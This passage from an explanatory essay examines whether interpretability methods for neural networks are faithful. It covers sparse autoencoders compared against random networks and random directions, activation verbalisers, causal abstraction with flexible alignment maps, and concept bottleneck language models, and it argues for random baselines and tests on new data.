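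x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where each d is a learned direction and each z is the strength of that feature. The encoder computes the strengths and the decoder holds the directions. Training rewards an accurate sum in which nearly all the strengths are zero.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name. Researchers therefore give a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

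In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed such scores for Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights were wholly or partly random. In one set of models, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In a second set, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. The third set was the models before training. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random embedding each time a word appeared.

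They trained SAEs on each version and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smallest models.

Features of the random networks mostly responded to particular words. One was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A description that mentions the word will accurately predict when such a feature is active. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these also had accurate descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference.

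The descriptions of random networks may even be true, since a network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received. But the score can't show that the network learned the feature or does anything interesting with it. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier comparisons, on one-layer language models and models of chess games, in which training made a clear difference.

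### Random directions in a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, using a trained network but making parts of the SAE random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

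These are results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The next column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the feature most relevant to a concept, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether replacing feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French.

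| SAE | Explained variance | One-feature probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the probing test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above chance, and the SAE with random directions scored 0.19 above chance. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, just as some phrases in a long random list will separate bird species. The auto-interpretability scores of the fully trained SAE and the SAE with the restricted decoder were also within 0.03 of each other.

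Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. The restricted decoder could also have learned a good deal in training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, so most of the performance doesn't depend on that extra freedom.

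Nobody knows the true features in a real network, so the researchers also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Some features were common and others very rare. Four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, so an explained variance of 71% is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

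Passing several tests adds little evidence if meaningless features usually pass them all too. With the pass rates of 95% and 90% from the first table, passing four independent tests would raise the probability from 50% to only 55%. Tests of the same SAE are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

De Santis and colleagues built a CBM from SAE features, treating each feature's name as a hypothesis. They trained a new concept layer on GPT-4.1's labels for the named concepts instead of using the features themselves as concept scores. This ties the scores more closely to the names but also passes on any mistakes in the labels.

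### Describing activations in words

Another approach is to have a language model describe activations directly. Researchers run text through a target model, insert the resulting activations into a second model, the verbaliser, and ask it a question about them. Correct answers do not necessarily reveal what the target model knows.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token and needs no training when the target and verbaliser are the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. For comparison, the researchers gave an untuned copy of the same model the original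 text and the question, but no activations.

| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| The same model with the text alone | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had the most lenient scoring. It inserted the activation at each of the verbaliser's layers in turn, and its answer counted as correct if any attempt was right.

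The activations might still have helped the verbaliser in a way that the text could not. To examine this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This approach did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

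To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target model on invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When they made up both the names and the facts, neither method got any answers right, although the target model had learned the facts.

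They then taught the verbaliser the made-up facts too. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, LIT was now right 24% of the time and Patchscopes 35%. When only the verbaliser had learned the facts, the averages were 27% and 37%. The target model's knowledge can't explain those scores, and accuracy was no higher when both models knew the facts. Guessing explains part of the scores in both cases, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers.

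These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and larger verbalisers might do better. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalisers on questions that the verbaliser and the target model answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that would be much better evidence that the answer comes from the activations.

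### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing a network's activations seems a safer test than asking questions about them. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and the algorithm outputs the other name.

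To test this, the researchers run the network on two sentences and replace the part of the first sentence's activations that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from the second. If the second sentence repeats the first of its names, the network should continue the first sentence with "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

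Before the swap, researchers have to find the variable in the activations. They use an alignment map, which converts the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the variable. After the swap, the map's inverse converts the list back into activations. Researchers train the map to make the swaps succeed, and usually restrict it to rotations and reflections, which are linear.

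Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- the activations in every layer identify the input;
- some set of activations in every layer can produce each possible output;
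- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a flexible map compute the answer the algorithm should give after a swap, and the third lets it produce activations that lead the network to that answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the rest of the network only has to convert the result into an output.

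The experiments succeeded even when the last condition wasn't met. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for names on Pythia models whose weights were still random. A flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although these models couldn't do the task. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

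The choice of map also affected conclusions about where a computation takes place. A small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. The intermediate results were easy to find with linear maps in the early layers and much harder in the third, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

The perfect scores did not extend to test sentences with names absent from the map's training data, where accuracy was low. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to make generalisation part of causal abstraction. The results for linear maps on the 410-million model also followed the model's ability at the task much more closely. The researchers find this intuitively reassuring but acknowledge that they can't justify it formally, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

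*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The proposed variable may still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a nonlinear form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under interventions, this does not establish where the network represents each variable.

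### The case for judging by practical tasks

Because explanations can be unreliable, some researchers want to judge interpretability methods by their success on practical tasks. Without such a test, people can easily accept an explanation because it sounds right. Korznikov and colleagues found SAE features with appealing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", even when parts of the SAE were random, and reading the descriptions more carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem.

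SAEs have also performed poorly on some practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on such tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. They also cite a benchmark in which simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. If a simpler method does a job better, a developer has little reason to use an SAE for it, however interesting the SAE's features look.

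This is a strong argument for testing explanations against outcomes, as the experiments with random baselines do. When only the task matters, as with a probe that flags cyberattacks, good performance under realistic conditions may be all a developer needs.

Explanations are harder to evaluate when people can't check the answers. Researchers can score a verbaliser on national currencies because they already know them, but they might then want to ask it whether a model is hiding something, which they can't check the same way. A verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge can score as well on currencies as one that reports the target model's knowledge, but only the second could help researchers find out what the model is hiding.

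### When a high score is good evidence

A high score is more informative when fewer unfaithful explanations can reach it and faithful ones still do. The most direct check is a random baseline, which has to match the claim. The claim that a network learned a feature should be tested against an untrained network, and the claim that a sparse autoencoder's directions matter should be tested against random directions. A verbaliser should be compared with a version that doesn't receive the activations, and a probe with one trained on something like Hewitt and Liang's random labels. A low baseline score is evidence against only the kind of mistake the baseline imitates.

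The usefulness of a performance check also depends on the reader, meaning whatever takes the explanation as input, whether that is a label predictor, a verbaliser or an alignment map. A reader trained on the concept scores can learn to use them in ways unrelated to the concepts' names. A fixed reader can't do this, which is why bad concepts on Elements were detectable with the fixed rule but not with a trained label predictor. Using a weak reader helps somewhat, because it can do less of the task itself, but even linear readers can recover a network's activations from random concepts.

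Testing on new data can expose explanations that rely on memorised examples or a coincidence in the training set. Suppose 90% of unfaithful explanations pass an ordinary test, but only one in nine of those passes on new names or new sources of images. Their pass rate falls to 10%. If faithful explanations still pass, this moves us from the first row of the table to the second. But the new data must break the misleading connection. More photographs of horses in fields, for example, won't show whether a score for "horse" depends on grass.

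Finally, changing the explanation should change the output in the way its meaning implies. If a model relies on "black wings" as evidence for crows, lowering that score should make "crow" less likely. Researchers must predict the effect before seeing the result, and they must not choose which part of the network to change by training on the effect being tested. Such training can find whatever change produces the right output, as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did.

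### What a low score shows

A fail is more informative than a pass when nearly any explanation can pass the test. In the first row of the table, a fail lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, while a pass raises it by barely one percentage point.

But a score may be low because the interpretability method failed to extract information that the network contains. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps a copy of its first input, and even their flexible map scored only about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network did contain the information and that the map was too small to use it. Similarly, the verbalisers' score of zero on made-up facts shows that they failed to report what the target model had learned, but not that the activations lacked that information.

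A low score can also mean that a faithful explanation is incomplete. The hard CBM with nine AwA2 concepts was wrong about a third of the time, but this error rate is no reason to doubt that it used those concepts. To find out why such a model is inaccurate, a developer can give the label predictor the true concepts. If accuracy rises sharply, the encoder was making mistakes, and if it stays low, either the concept list or the label predictor is inadequate.

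### Concept bottleneck language models

All these checks apply to language models with a concept layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built two versions of such a model in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, one that classifies text and one that generates it.

For the classifier, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a separate model scores every training text by its similarity to each concept's name. The researchers then correct the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it was listed for a different class from the text's own, and train the concept layer on the corrected scores. On Yelp reviews, the correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The average gain over four datasets was about 3.5 percentage points.

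Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better concept scores. But the correction uses the class label, much as the "bird pizza" labels did. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price scores zero on that concept. The concept layer may then learn to use "overpriced" as a general sign of a negative review. Either better concept scores or this use of the class label could explain the higher accuracy. Repeating the training with random words in place of the concept names, assigned to classes in the same way, would help distinguish the two explanations.

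People who saw a concept's name beside the texts that activated it most rated the match 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for an earlier approach. These ratings are evidence that the names fit the strongest examples, but they provide less evidence about weaker activations, which can also affect a prediction.

In a more direct test, removing "overpriced" from the trained model changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about high prices. We would expect this if the concept meant what its name suggests, but to interpret the 79%, we would need to know how many borderline negative reviews mention high prices anyway. If the unit simply measured how negative a review was, removing it would mostly change borderline cases, whatever they complained about.

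Moreau and colleagues try to prevent leakage in text models by adding a penalty for it to the training loss. They also replace the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve wherever a linear predictor would have a single weight. The more flexible predictor removes one reason for concept scores to leak. But it can also use information in the scores that a linear predictor would miss, so good accuracy is weaker evidence that the scores represent the concepts they are named after.

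Text generation is harder to explain with a few concepts, because no short list covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore add unnamed units beside the concept layer, as in a hybrid CBM. To keep the named concepts out of those units, they use adversarial training against a linear classifier that detects the concepts in them.

They tested the model by setting one concept, such as "sport", to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the generated text matched that concept.

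| Dataset | Classes | Concept accuracy, with adversarial training | Concept accuracy, without | Steering success, with | Steering success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 14 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

Concept accuracy hardly differed between the two versions, so it did not reveal that one responded to its concepts far better than the other. Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. That is roughly right for film reviews, but 52% among four classes and 21% among fourteen are well above chance, so the units had some influence on the text even without this training.

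Successful steering shows that setting a concept to an extreme value can control the topic or tone, but not how much the concept contributed to text generated without intervention. A "sport" unit can't explain why a report names one team and not another, so that information has to come through the unnamed units. The adversarial training also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so some information about the concepts may remain in those units in another form.

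Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with one unit for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on its test set. As with Wang and colleagues' probes, testing it on harmful requests from a new source would be more informative than getting another high score on requests from the original source.
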